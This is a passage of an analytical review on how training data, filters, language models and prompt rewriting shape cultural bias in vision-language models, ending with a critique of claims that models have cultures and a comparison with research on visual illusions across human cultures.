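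For the largest network, training on 100 billion pairs instead of 10 billion hardly changed accuracy on ImageNet (74.4 to 75.1 per cent) or caption search on COCO (58.0 to 57.5). But accuracy at guessing the country of a Dollar Street photograph rose from 40.9 to 46.3 per cent, and caption search in Telugu, which makes up less than 0.04 per cent of the web pages, rose from 26.9 to 34.7. Accuracy at naming things improved much less, by 1.3 points on landmarks, 1.2 on household items and 0.1 on GeoDE. So the significant gain Wang and colleagues report for cultural diversity comes mainly from recognising where a picture was taken.

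Adding text in a language does not necessarily add images of its speakers' surroundings, either. Wang and colleagues increased the share of seven rare languages, including Bengali, Swahili and Maori, from 0.8 per cent of the data to 7 per cent. With 100 billion pairs, the success rate of searches in those languages rose from 25.0 to 29.9 per cent, averaged over finding captions for images and images for captions, but the average over the cultural tests rose only from 56.0 to 56.7. With the two smaller datasets, the cultural average fell slightly.

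### The same object with a different appearance

A stove can be a gas range in one home and an open fire between stones in another. Both have the same label, so a model that recognises some stoves may still miss others. The Dollar Street dataset can be used to test this because it records each home's income. Pouget and colleagues' English-only model correctly identified 29.9 per cent of the items from the poorest homes and 62.4 per cent of those from the richest. Training on translated worldwide data narrowed this gap from 32.5 to 27.4 percentage points. It raised accuracy for pictures from Africa and South America and lowered it for those from North America and Europe.

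Adding data from the same kind of source didn't close the gap. Wang and colleagues' largest network had a gap of 32.2 points after training on 1 billion different pairs and 32.1 points after training on 100 billion. They list reduced disparities as a benefit of scale, but for this network, the reduction was in the differences between world regions on GeoDE, which were only about three points to begin with. Perhaps people rarely post photographs of a poor household's stove or bed in any language, so a bigger crawl won't include many. The labels could also contribute to the gap, because both teams matched Dollar Street's topics to ImageNet categories, which may fit the contents of richer homes better.

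### Filters that remove regional variety

Quality filters can have a similar effect to language filters, but they are harder to notice because they don't mention language or place. For instance, LAION's filter could discard an image of a mask if OpenAI's CLIP couldn't match the mask's local name to the image. Wang and colleagues tested how such a filter affects trained models. They compared 5 billion English pairs selected by a CLIP model with 5 billion English pairs chosen at random, so the language of the captions can't explain the difference. They selected a third set of the same size using a classifier they had trained on web data to detect mismatched pairs. The table gives accuracy in per cent after 30 billion training examples.

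| | Random English pairs | CLIP filter | Classifier filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.7 | 76.1 | 73.6 |
| Finding the caption for a photograph (COCO) | 63.0 | 66.0 | 63.8 |
| Landmarks | 55.8 | 53.6 | 29.8 |
| Household items | 50.6 | 48.6 | 52.9 |
| Country of a household photograph | 27.5 | 17.2 | 12.2 |

Both filters greatly reduced the model's ability to tell where a photograph came from, and the CLIP filter did so at every length of training that Wang and colleagues tried. The CLIP filter's effect on landmarks is less certain, because the filtered model was ahead at every length tested from 1 to 20 billion examples and fell behind only at 30 billion. The classifier filter gave the worst results on landmarks and countries but the best on household items, a difference that a single score for "cultural diversity" would hide. The household items result contradicts the paper's statement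 that filtering lowered results on every test of diversity.

Worldwide data still helps after filtering. Pouget and colleagues removed about 60 per cent of their pairs with a filter trained on data from all languages, and models trained on the translated worldwide data still beat those trained on English data on landmarks, household items and GeoDE.

### What people mention in captions

Two people can caption the same scene differently, and a model trained on their captions learns from what they mention. Ye, Santy and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic and Expressive Variation in Image Captions Across Languages*, translated XM3600 captions from seven languages into English and compared the objects, attributes and relations in each. Sets of captions in three different languages mentioned 46 per cent more objects and 66 per cent more relations than sets in a single language. Part of this gap may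 come from comparing sets of unequal size, because XM3600 has only about two captions per picture in each language. On average, any two languages shared 63 per cent of the objects and 40 per cent of the relations.

Ye and colleagues connect this with psychology findings that Americans tend to describe the main object and its attributes, whereas Japanese people attend more to relations between objects. Their caption counts don't show that contrast. The Japanese captions mentioned more objects, attributes and relations than the English ones, but both had about 0.6 relations per object, and the Japanese captions had more attributes per object (0.72 against 0.49). Pouget and colleagues also noticed that the non-English captions in XM3600 are more detailed, and suspect that this reflects the individual annotators rather than their cultures.

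Models pick up these captioning habits, whatever causes them. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned a model on captions translated from Japanese into English. On a measure of how well two captions agree in content, the model scored 0.27 against other captions translated from Japanese and 0.23 against captions originally written in English. Since all the captions were in English by then, the model had learned something about what the Japanese annotators mentioned or how they phrased it. Matching these habits is closer than naming a landmark to perceiving images as a group of people does, but captions can leave out much of what people saw.

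Translation matters for the same reason. *Quantifying the Gaps Between Translation and Native Perception in Training* (2024) reports that image search works differently with captions written in a language than with captions translated into it from English. Translating captions into English gives an English model observations made by speakers of other languages. *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (2024) compared CLIP models trained on the best-matching 30 per cent of image-caption pairs, chosen with or without translating the captions first. Translation raised accuracy on GeoDE by 4.2 points on average. The gain was largest for Africa, at 5.5 points, and second largest for Europe, so the benefit wasn't confined to regions that English captions neglect.

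*Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) concludes that speakers of all languages omit some kinds of information from captions, such as what is absent from a picture. The paper tested reasoning that requires this information, and a model trained on translated captions did worse than an OpenCLIP model trained on LAION's English captions. The two models' training data came from different pools, however, so the comparison is weak evidence about language.

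### Emotions in art, in English and Chinese

Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *See It from My Perspective*, looked for the source of cultural differences in models that answer questions about pictures. These models connect an image encoder to a language model that has already learned from text alone. For each task, the researchers defined Western bias as a ratio:

$$\text{bias}=\frac{\text{score on the Western set}}{\text{score on the East Asian set}}$$

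A model that is right on 60 per cent of the Western examples and 40 per cent of the East Asian ones has a bias of 1.5, the ratio of the two accuracies. The bias can fall towards 1 because the model improves on the East Asian examples or because it gets worse on the Western ones.

The three tasks were naming Dollar Street items, answering questions about photographs and naming the emotion in an artwork. The ratio was above 1 in more than 90 per cent of the released models' results. Asking in Chinese instead of English lowered the ratio in only 15 of 30 comparisons.

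To find out why, Ananthram and colleagues built six models with the same CLIP image encoder. Three used Llama2, trained mostly on English text, and three used Baichuan2, trained on a balanced mix of English and Chinese. Both language models have 7 billion parameters and were trained on about 2 trillion tokens. The researchers connected each to the image encoder using about 750,000 image-text examples in English, in Chinese or in both. The Chinese examples were machine translations of the English ones, so the pictures and their content stayed the same. The table gives the bias on artworks.

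| Language model | Language of the image-text examples | English prompt | Chinese prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2 | Same as the prompt | 2.20 | 1.82 |
| Baichuan2 | Same as the prompt | 1.98 | 1.16 |
| Llama2 | Both | 2.65 | 1.40 |
| Baichuan2 | Both | 3.40 | About 1.16 |

Replacing Llama2 with Baichuan2 lowered the bias from 1.82 to 1.16 with Chinese prompts, and lowered it slightly with English prompts. On questions about photographs from English-speaking countries and China, the same replacement lowered the bias from 1.50 to 1.17 with Chinese prompts. The value of 1.50 may be too high, because the two sets of questions came from different benchmarks and the Chinese set may be harder. The drop is more reliable, because both models answered the same questions.

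Switching the prompt to Chinese lowered the bias by 17 per cent with Llama2 and by 41 per cent with Baichuan2. In the first two rows, the language of the image-text examples changes along with the prompt, so these figures combine two effects. The last row is a cleaner comparison because a single model answered both prompts, with a bias of 3.40 in English and about 1.16 in Chinese.

Adding Chinese image-text examples had no consistent effect on the tasks with objectively correct answers. On artworks, it brought the model's answers closer to the labels given by speakers of the prompt's language, which made the English answers more Western. That change, from 1.98 to 3.40, is larger than any in the table from replacing the language model. Ananthram and colleagues' conclusion that the text-only training mattered most therefore applies only to reducing Western bias.

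They suggest that a language model learns cultural associations from ordinary text, while short captions contain few of them and translated captions even fewer. They also looked up the word nearest to each of the models' internal states as the models processed artworks. Llama2's nearest words were English even when it answered in Chinese. Baichuan2's were in both languages and were closer to the reasons Chinese annotators had given for their labels.

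So this difference in how models interpret pictures came from text. All six models had the same image encoder, so an audit of that encoder alone would have missed the difference. The language-mix explanation is less certain than the finding itself, because Llama2 and Baichuan2 come from different developers and differ in more than how much Chinese text they were trained on.

The artworks are also the only part of the study that tests perception. For one group of them, most English speakers chose a positive emotion and most Chinese speakers a negative one, or the reverse. A model's answer can match at most one side. On this group, a ratio of 1 means the model agrees equally often with both sides, and a ratio below 1 means it agrees more often with the Chinese speakers. Baichuan2 with Chinese prompts scored 1.23, far less than Llama2's 2.47, but it still agreed with the English speakers more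 often.

Later work complicates the comparison between text and image-text training. *Multilingual Training and Evaluation Resources for Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested newer language models on CVQA, which measures recognition and local knowledge, and concludes that the language model's capacity matters more than multilingual fine-tuning. The results for LLaMA-3.2-3B fit this conclusion, since its score was 43.7 per cent after English training and 44.0 when other languages were added in the second stage. But multilingual training raised LLaMA-3.1-8B's score from 40.5 to 47.8 per cent, which does not fit the conclusion.

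When a prompt changes from English to Chinese, a model's answers may change partly because the model is weaker in Chinese. *MultiInpaintCOCO* (2026) gave models a picture with a correct non-English caption and an incorrect English one, and most of them favored the English caption. The bias appeared both in models with two encoders, like CLIP, and in models that write answers.

In *Contrasting Cognitive Styles in Vision-Language Models*, Sabir, Azinovič and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct test of whether models perceive images as people from a particular culture do. They compared picture descriptions by models trained mainly on Japanese with those by models trained mainly on English, to see whether one group focused more on context and the other on single objects. They report that the models reproduce the cultural patterns in their training data. But a model could learn a Japanese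 style of description from text alone, as Baichuan2 seems to have learned Chinese associations, without any difference in how its image encoder represents images. Repeating the test with the same image encoder in both kinds of model would show how much of the contrast comes from the language model.

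## Whether a recognition profile shows that a model has a culture

Boisnard goes further than the language experiments and attributes a culture to each model, arguing that the models' divergent answers allow one to infer "the foundations of their respective training regimes and, by extension, their cultures". The inference goes from the answers to a lasting disposition in the model, then to the training data, and then to a culture.

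### Why the claim is attractive

Boisnard defines a model's culture as the aggregated effect of statistical regularities, without crediting the model with intentions or understanding. On this view, a training set resembles an archive in the philosopher Michel Foucault's sense. It makes some associations likely and others unlikely, without determining what a model can produce. People acquire many associations in much the same way. Someone who reads exhibition catalogues may connect an African mask with looted art, while someone who browses furniture shops may connect it with wall decoration, without either deciding to. If one model learned from catalogues and another from shops, comparing their outputs would be a sensible way to find the difference, because no developer wrote it down.

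Impett and Offert make a related claim in a passage that Boisnard quotes from *There Is a Digital Art History* (2023): "looking at data with multimodal models means looking at multimodal models with data". An art historian who uses CLIP to find political paintings learns about both the paintings and CLIP's concept of politics. This point about method requires only that the analysis depend on concepts in the model, and it leaves open whose concepts those are.

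In *Culture machine*, Munn and Badri (2025) examine the list of 500,000 terms that MetaCLIP's developers used to select and balance captions, treating it as a map of what counts as culture for the model. Language-detection software classed nearly two thirds of the first 100,000 entries as English. Sport and violence dominate the roughly 4,000 entries that name events by year, which range from the 1900 Galveston hurricane to the 2026 football World Cup. More than 300 entries contain "history", on subjects from Afghanistan to pizza, but only one of these also contains "war". Munn and Badri counted 92 entries for colonialism and six for postcolonialism.

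They describe their subject as process rather than bias. The list is good evidence about the process because it fixed the range of topics before training began, but it is weaker evidence about what the model learned. Each entry is a search term rather than a training example, and some terms match far more captions than others, even after balancing, so the number of entries on a subject doesn't show how much training material there was on it. The list also doesn't record how the captions describe the things they name.

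### Three meanings of "culture"

Researchers use "culture" for at least three different things. A model can carry traces of its training data, as when its gender associations follow the counts in LAION-400M. It can be competent with a group's objects and symbols, which is what most "cultural" benchmarks measure. *Benchmarking Vision Language Models for Cultural Understanding* (2024), for instance, uses questions written by annotators from 11 countries, each a native of the country they wrote about or a resident for at least 18 years. Or a model can notice, picture or value things as a particular group of people does.

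| Meaning | What the model does | What this leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Traces of a corpus | Reproduces associations found in its training data | Whether any group of people holds them |
| Competence | Recognises and explains a group's objects and symbols | Whether it values them as the group does |
| Shared way of seeing | Agrees with a group's members where outsiders disagree | Where it learned to do so |

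Boisnard defines culture in terms of traces. By that definition every trained model has a culture, and no audit is needed to establish it. But Boisnard also claims that OpenAI's model reproduces the hierarchies of Western museums and that SigLIP applies the vocabulary of contemporary critical theory. These claims attribute the outlooks of particular communities to the models, so they require evidence of a shared way of seeing.

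Evidence of culture in people comes from many individuals. Pera, Martino and colleagues (2026), in *Billions of Sketches Reveal Hidden Cultural Variation in Human Concepts*, analysed 2.6 billion drawings of common concepts from 236 countries and territories. Similarities between countries' drawings matched established measures of cultural distance 45 per cent more closely than text-based similarities did. Boisnard tested one model per corpus, and a single model supplies only one set of answers. The nearest thing to a population would be several models trained on the same corpus with different seeds. If they agreed with one another about which paintings are political, and disagreed with models trained on another corpus, that would at least show that the corpus has a characteristic effect.

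Each step of the inference has a rival explanation, and each rival has a check that could exclude it.

| Step | Rival explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|
| From answers to a disposition | The wording, answer scale or lack of a neutral option produced the result | Several wordings and formats, control images, ranks instead of shares |
| From the disposition to the data | The loss, network, seed or surrounding software produced it | Retrain with only the data changed, and run the model without the software |
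| From the data to a community | The pattern comes from a filter or a mixture of sources that no group shares | Compare the model with several groups whose members agree among themselves |

### From answers to a disposition

The shares in the artwork audit depend on where zero falls, and the illusory-face experiments showed that category descriptions can strongly steer a model. Language models' answers to opinion surveys also depend on how the questions are presented. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for an option's text instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries.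 Two auditors using different formats could therefore match the same model to different countries.

Khan and colleagues also had the models judge 600 pairs of job application letters, which GPT-4o had rewritten so that the two letters in each pair expressed opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking the models for reasons before the rating produced the largest shifts, especially in the preference between long-term and short-term thinking. Preferences about hierarchy moved little under any of the changes. Instability therefore varies by topic, so an auditor has to measure it for each one.

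In a further experiment, Khan and colleagues tested the claim by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values human lives differently according to nationality. The claim was based on forced choices between two outcomes. Khan and colleagues compared 11 countries using four answer options, none of them neutral, and also found an unequal ranking. When they added a fifth option, "no preference", GPT-4o chose it every time. The ranking is still more than noise, since an unequal ranking appeared in both studies and a system that must choose might act on it. The neutral answer could also be a habit acquired in training. But the experiment shows that GPT-4o doesn't express the same preference in every format.

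CLIP has no way to abstain. Its score on an axis almost always falls on one side or the other, and even the label "apolitical neutral" describes the picture rather than marking an abstention.

Results on one topic may also fail to predict results on another. Khan and colleagues had the models answer a values survey on behalf of 65 countries, then grouped the countries by their scores on six dimensions. Groupings based on only one or two of those dimensions matched the full grouping about as poorly as random groupings would, and the same was true of survey data from people. An "institutional" or "semiotic" outlook that Boisnard infers from a handful of axes might likewise fail to predict results on another axis.

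Instructing a model to take a country's point of view didn't solve the problem. The distance between the models' answers and the human answers was 6.1 times the distance between different countries' answers, and still 1.9 times after the researchers optimised the prompt. Part of this gap may come from comparing a single respondent with national averages, because an individual citizen can also be far from the average. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) reports a different failure, in which language models' answers for all countries were similar and near the middle of the scale. Such a model looks well aligned with any country whose people also answer near the middle.

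The geometry of the embedding space can also produce what looks like a disposition. Boisnard reports that Picasso's works lead towards African masks in the embedding space but not the other way round, and interprets this as a genealogy that privileges Picasso. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so the asymmetry must come from comparing neighbourhoods or from the two-dimensional map used to display the works. For example, if three points lie on a line at 0, 3 and 4, the nearest neighbour of the point at 0 is the point at 3, but the nearest neighbour of the point at 3 is the point at 4. In the same way, if the masks resemble one another more than they resemble any Picasso, the asymmetry appears even if nothing privileges Picasso.

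### From the disposition to the data

Boisnard attributes SigLIP's response to the masks to WebLI, but describes WebLI differently from one result to the next. That would be a problem even if the response survived every change of wording. SigLIP puts the largest share of works on the "political" side and the smallest on the "colonial" side. Boisnard explains the political result by suggesting that captions present African art in terms of colonialism, resistance and cultural identity, and the colonial result by suggesting that WebLI contains too little postcolonial criticism or that SigLIP has a different concept of exoticism. Boisnard also attributes SigLIP's high share for "subversion" to the critical vocabulary of art history, and its score for Vermeer's *The Music Lesson* to critical readings of the bourgeois home as a place of gendered power.

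A dataset could be rich in some kinds of critical theory and poor in others, so these explanations don't strictly contradict one another. But Boisnard formed each one after seeing the result, and could have explained the opposite result just as easily. Chance is also a plausible explanation, because there are only three models. If the zero points are arbitrary, the model with the highest share on one axis has a one-in-three chance of having the lowest on another.

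Boisnard's published scores could test part of this explanation. If WebLI's captions connect masks with colonialism, SigLIP should rank the masks near the top of the colonial axis, even if few works score above zero. For OpenCLIP, a researcher could count captions for every artist, as suggested earlier for the masks, and record the order those counts predict before looking at the model's ranking.

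Sometimes the behaviour comes from a component other than the image model. Ananthram and colleagues changed how a system interpreted the emotions in artworks by replacing its language model while keeping its image encoder. Commercial image generators also contain a language model, which rewrites the user's prompt before the image model receives it. Users typically can't switch this step off.

Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, examined how DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image 1.5 rewrite prompts. They wrote 280 descriptions of everyday situations, such as "a living room", and submitted each in English without a location, then in 31 combinations of language and place, such as "a living room in Italy" in Italian. The rewritten prompts for the US were closest to those without a location. For Swiss and Nordic settings,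 at least one of ten characteristic words, such as "snow", "alpine" or "chalet", appeared in 77 to 96 per cent of the rewritten prompts, whatever their topic.

To test whether the rewriting affected the pictures, the researchers gave both the original prompts and GPT-Image's rewritten ones to two image models with no rewriting step, SDXL Lightning and Flux 2 Dev. The test covered the US, the UK, Australia and India. Another model described the pictures, and the researchers looked for words characteristic of each country. "Kangaroo" and "outback" were characteristic of Australia, and "pub" and "cobblestone" of the UK, only when the prompts had been rewritten. The image models were the same in both conditions, so their training can't explain the difference. India was a partial exception, because the image models produced bindis and dhotis even from the original prompts. The rewriting added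 marigolds and the Taj Mahal.

The experiment traces part of the cause to the model that rewrites the prompts, but doesn't explain where that model's stereotypes come from. Depending on the commercial system, only 33 to 46 per cent of the words that distinguished descriptions of one country's pictures also distinguished its rewritten prompts. The rest could come from the image model or from the model that described the pictures. An auditor who runs CLIP directly avoids the rewriting problem, but anyone who tests a finished product has to establish which component produced the answer.

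### From the data to a community

Even a proven effect of the training data may not reflect any community's outlook. A web corpus mixes material from shops, museums and blogs, and a filter then removes much of it, so the resulting associations could be a blend that nobody holds.

National labels don't solve this. In *Back to the Communities* (2025), residents of several countries judged generated pictures of their own cultures. Some of the "Swiss" pictures showed Bavarian lederhosen. The only Swiss German participant consistently marked them down, while the Swiss French participants didn't notice the mistake. One person is very little evidence, but the example shows why "agrees with the Swiss" needs a more precise definition.

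*Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) introduces VOIR DIRE, a benchmark that comes closer to testing a shared way of seeing. It contains 626 generated pictures of food, clothing and architecture, half American and half mainland Chinese, each with a question to be answered with a rating from 1 to 5. Convenience-store food, for example, suggests low quality to many Americans but fresh, reliable meals to many people in China. Five US and five Chinese annotators, all familiar with both cultures, rated every picture.

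Annotators agreed well within each group, with reliability scores of 0.86 for the US group and 0.74 for the Chinese group, but the correlation between the groups was −0.12. Both groups still agreed on which culture each picture belonged to. All the annotators were competent with the objects but valued them differently, so the benchmark separates competence from a way of seeing.

Lee and colleagues then tested three models from US developers (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Scout) and three from Chinese developers (GLM-5, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3-VL-Flash). The table gives the average distance between the models' ratings and each group's.

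| Pictures and models | Distance from US annotators | Distance from Chinese annotators |
|---|---|---|
| American pictures, all six models | 0.87 | 1.10 |
| Chinese pictures, all six models | 1.83 | 0.94 |
| Chinese pictures, US models | 1.74 | 1.00 |
| Chinese pictures, Chinese models | 1.92 | 0.88 |

All six models appear to lean towards the Chinese annotators on Chinese pictures. Much of this comes from how they use the scale. For a model's ratings $r_i$, the US ratings $u_i$ and the Chinese ratings $c_i$ of *n* pictures, the measure of lean is

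$$\Delta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|r_i-u_i|-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|r_i-c_i|$$

A positive value means that the model's ratings are closer to those of the Chinese annotators. Suppose a model rates every picture 4. If the Americans rate one picture 2 and the Chinese annotators rate it 4, that picture contributes 2 − 0 = 2. If the Americans rate a second picture 4 and the Chinese annotators rate it 3, it contributes 0 − 1 = −1. The average is +0.5, so the model appears to lean toward the Chinese annotators even though its ratings don't depend on the pictures.

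The real models behaved somewhat like this. Only 6 to 16 per cent of their ratings were 1 or 2, and only 10 to 24 per cent were that low on the 213 pictures that the US annotators rated 2 or lower. On average, the models rated American pictures 0.16 points higher than Chinese ones, whereas the US annotators rated them 2.20 points higher and the Chinese annotators rated them 0.85 points lower. The models therefore barely distinguished the two kinds of picture, and the slight difference was in the same direction as the US annotators'.

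Lee and colleagues conclude that a cultural orientation remains after the scale problem is partly corrected. When they told the models to answer as an American would, five of the six still rated Chinese pictures more like the Chinese annotators did. But even with the most effective American instructions, the models gave low ratings to only 22 to 27 per cent of the pictures that the US annotators had rated low, so the remaining lean could come partly from how the models use the scale. The correlations are better evidence because they don't depend on a model's average rating or spread. Every model's ratings correlated more strongly with those of the Chinese annotators, although avoiding the bottom of the scale can distort a correlation too. Lee and colleagues also point out that the direction of the lean depends on which pictures they selected.

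A model's country of origin mattered little. Over all the pictures, the lean towards the Chinese annotators was about 0.10 points smaller in US models than in Chinese ones, while it differed by about 0.5 points between instructions. Correlations showed no significant effect of origin. The reported significance of the 0.10 points is doubtful, because it was calculated from thousands of ratings that came from only six models. There are 20 ways to divide six models into two groups of three, so even if the three Chinese models had the three strongest leans, a random division would produce that result one time in 20.

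A model's country of origin is also only a proxy for its training data, which Lee and colleagues could not inspect. Chinese and US models leaned in the same direction on Chinese pictures, when they should have leaned in opposite directions if each group had simply absorbed its own country's way of seeing. Giving the models five ratings from US annotators as examples also had nearly the same effect as giving them five from Chinese annotators.

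### The same inference about people

Psychologists have disputed a similar inference about people for over a century. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. In the 1960s, Segall and colleagues tested nearly 2,000 people from 16 cultures. American students showed a large effect, while San hunter-gatherers in southern Africa showed almost none. Segall and colleagues attributed the difference to carpentry, arguing that people who grow up among rectangular buildings, unlike those who grow up among round huts, learn to interpret such arrowheads as the corners of walls. Henrich and colleagues later called the illusion "a kind of culturally evolved by-product" and made it a leading example of why psychology shouldn't generalise from Western samples.

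Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, argue that this account is almost certainly false. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) Their evidence concerns the supposed cause more than the original measurements:

- Guppies raised in a transparent tank with gravel and plants learned to swim to the longer of two lines for food, and then chose the line that looks longer to people.
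- Photographs of grass, trees and hills contain the statistical regularities that would produce the illusion, to the same degree as scenes with buildings.
- The illusion persists when curves, dots or faces replace the arrowheads.
- It also occurs in touch. One study found that a raised line had to be 1.30 times as long as another to feel equal to it, and the corresponding ratio for vision was 1.28.
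- People born blind experience the illusion once surgery gives them sight.

The field data are also inconsistent. In 1905 the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers reported that two forest-dwelling peoples in India, the Urális and Sholagas, experienced the illusion more strongly than English participants did. Amir and Firestone also cite a computer model of part of the visual system that shows the illusion, so the structure of a visual system may be enough to produce it. They mainly argue against the claim that culture creates the illusion. The weaker claim that surroundings strengthen or weaken a tendency everyone has is harder to refute with evidence from fish.

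Other researchers have replied with different illusions. The Coffer illusion is a pattern in which viewers can see either rectangles or circles. According to *Major urban-rural differences in perception of a visual illusion*, 97 per cent of US and UK participants saw only rectangles or saw them first, while 96 per cent of Himba participants from traditional Namibian villages saw only circles or saw them first. *Beyond Muller-Lyer*, a direct response to Amir and Firestone, compares people in the UK and US, a Namibian town and rural Namibian villages, and reports profound differences. The groups differed even in whether they mentally completed partly hidden shapes, which psychologists had assumed everyone does. In *Visual illusions reveal wide range of cross-cultural differences in visual perception*, rural Namibians often failed to see what was obvious to UK and US participants, and the reverse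 also happened.

Both sides could be right about the illusions they studied. The Müller-Lyer illusion may arise in everyone, while experience may determine how people first read an ambiguous pattern. A difference as large as the one in the Coffer illusion is very unlikely to be noise, but its cause is unclear. Villagers and city dwellers differ in housing, schooling and familiarity with printed images, among other things. Controlled comparisons can test these possible causes one at a time. PsyPost's *carefully controlled study finds visual illusions are not affected by literacy* describes an experiment with groups matched for socioeconomic status, using 22 illusions and 22 control images that lacked the features that cause the illusions. Literacy made no detectable difference, which removes one explanation, at least for those participants.

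Even if buildings do shape the illusion, the effect of culture would be indirect. Cognition and Culture's *Culture and Perception, part II* explains that material culture changes the visual environment, which affects the visual system. A training set could affect an image encoder in a similar way. The encoder would then reflect the images it was trained on without having acquired the values of the people who built it.

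### What a sound claim would report

A claim that a model has a culture should first state which meaning of culture it uses and which system it covers, including the model version, image preprocessing and any prompt rewriting. If culture means traces of a training corpus, the report should give ranks under several wordings, results on control images and the variation between seeds. It should also include caption counts or a retraining run that links the pattern to the data. If culture means competence, the report should give separate results for each group and each kind of object, and say who took the pictures and wrote the labels.

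A claim that a model shares a group's way of seeing also needs data from people. The report should show how closely the members of each group agree with one another and how closely the model matches each group. A useful baseline is to leave out one member at a time and measure how closely that person matches the rest of the group. If the model matches the group as closely as the omitted member does on questions where the groups disagree, it has reproduced the group's judgments on those questions.

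Boisnard's results so far show only that, with one pair of texts, SigLIP and OpenAI's model rank some of the African masks very differently. An auditor could test whether either ranking matches a community's way of seeing by asking several curators in Dakar and several in Paris to rank the same works, then comparing each model's ranking with those of both groups.
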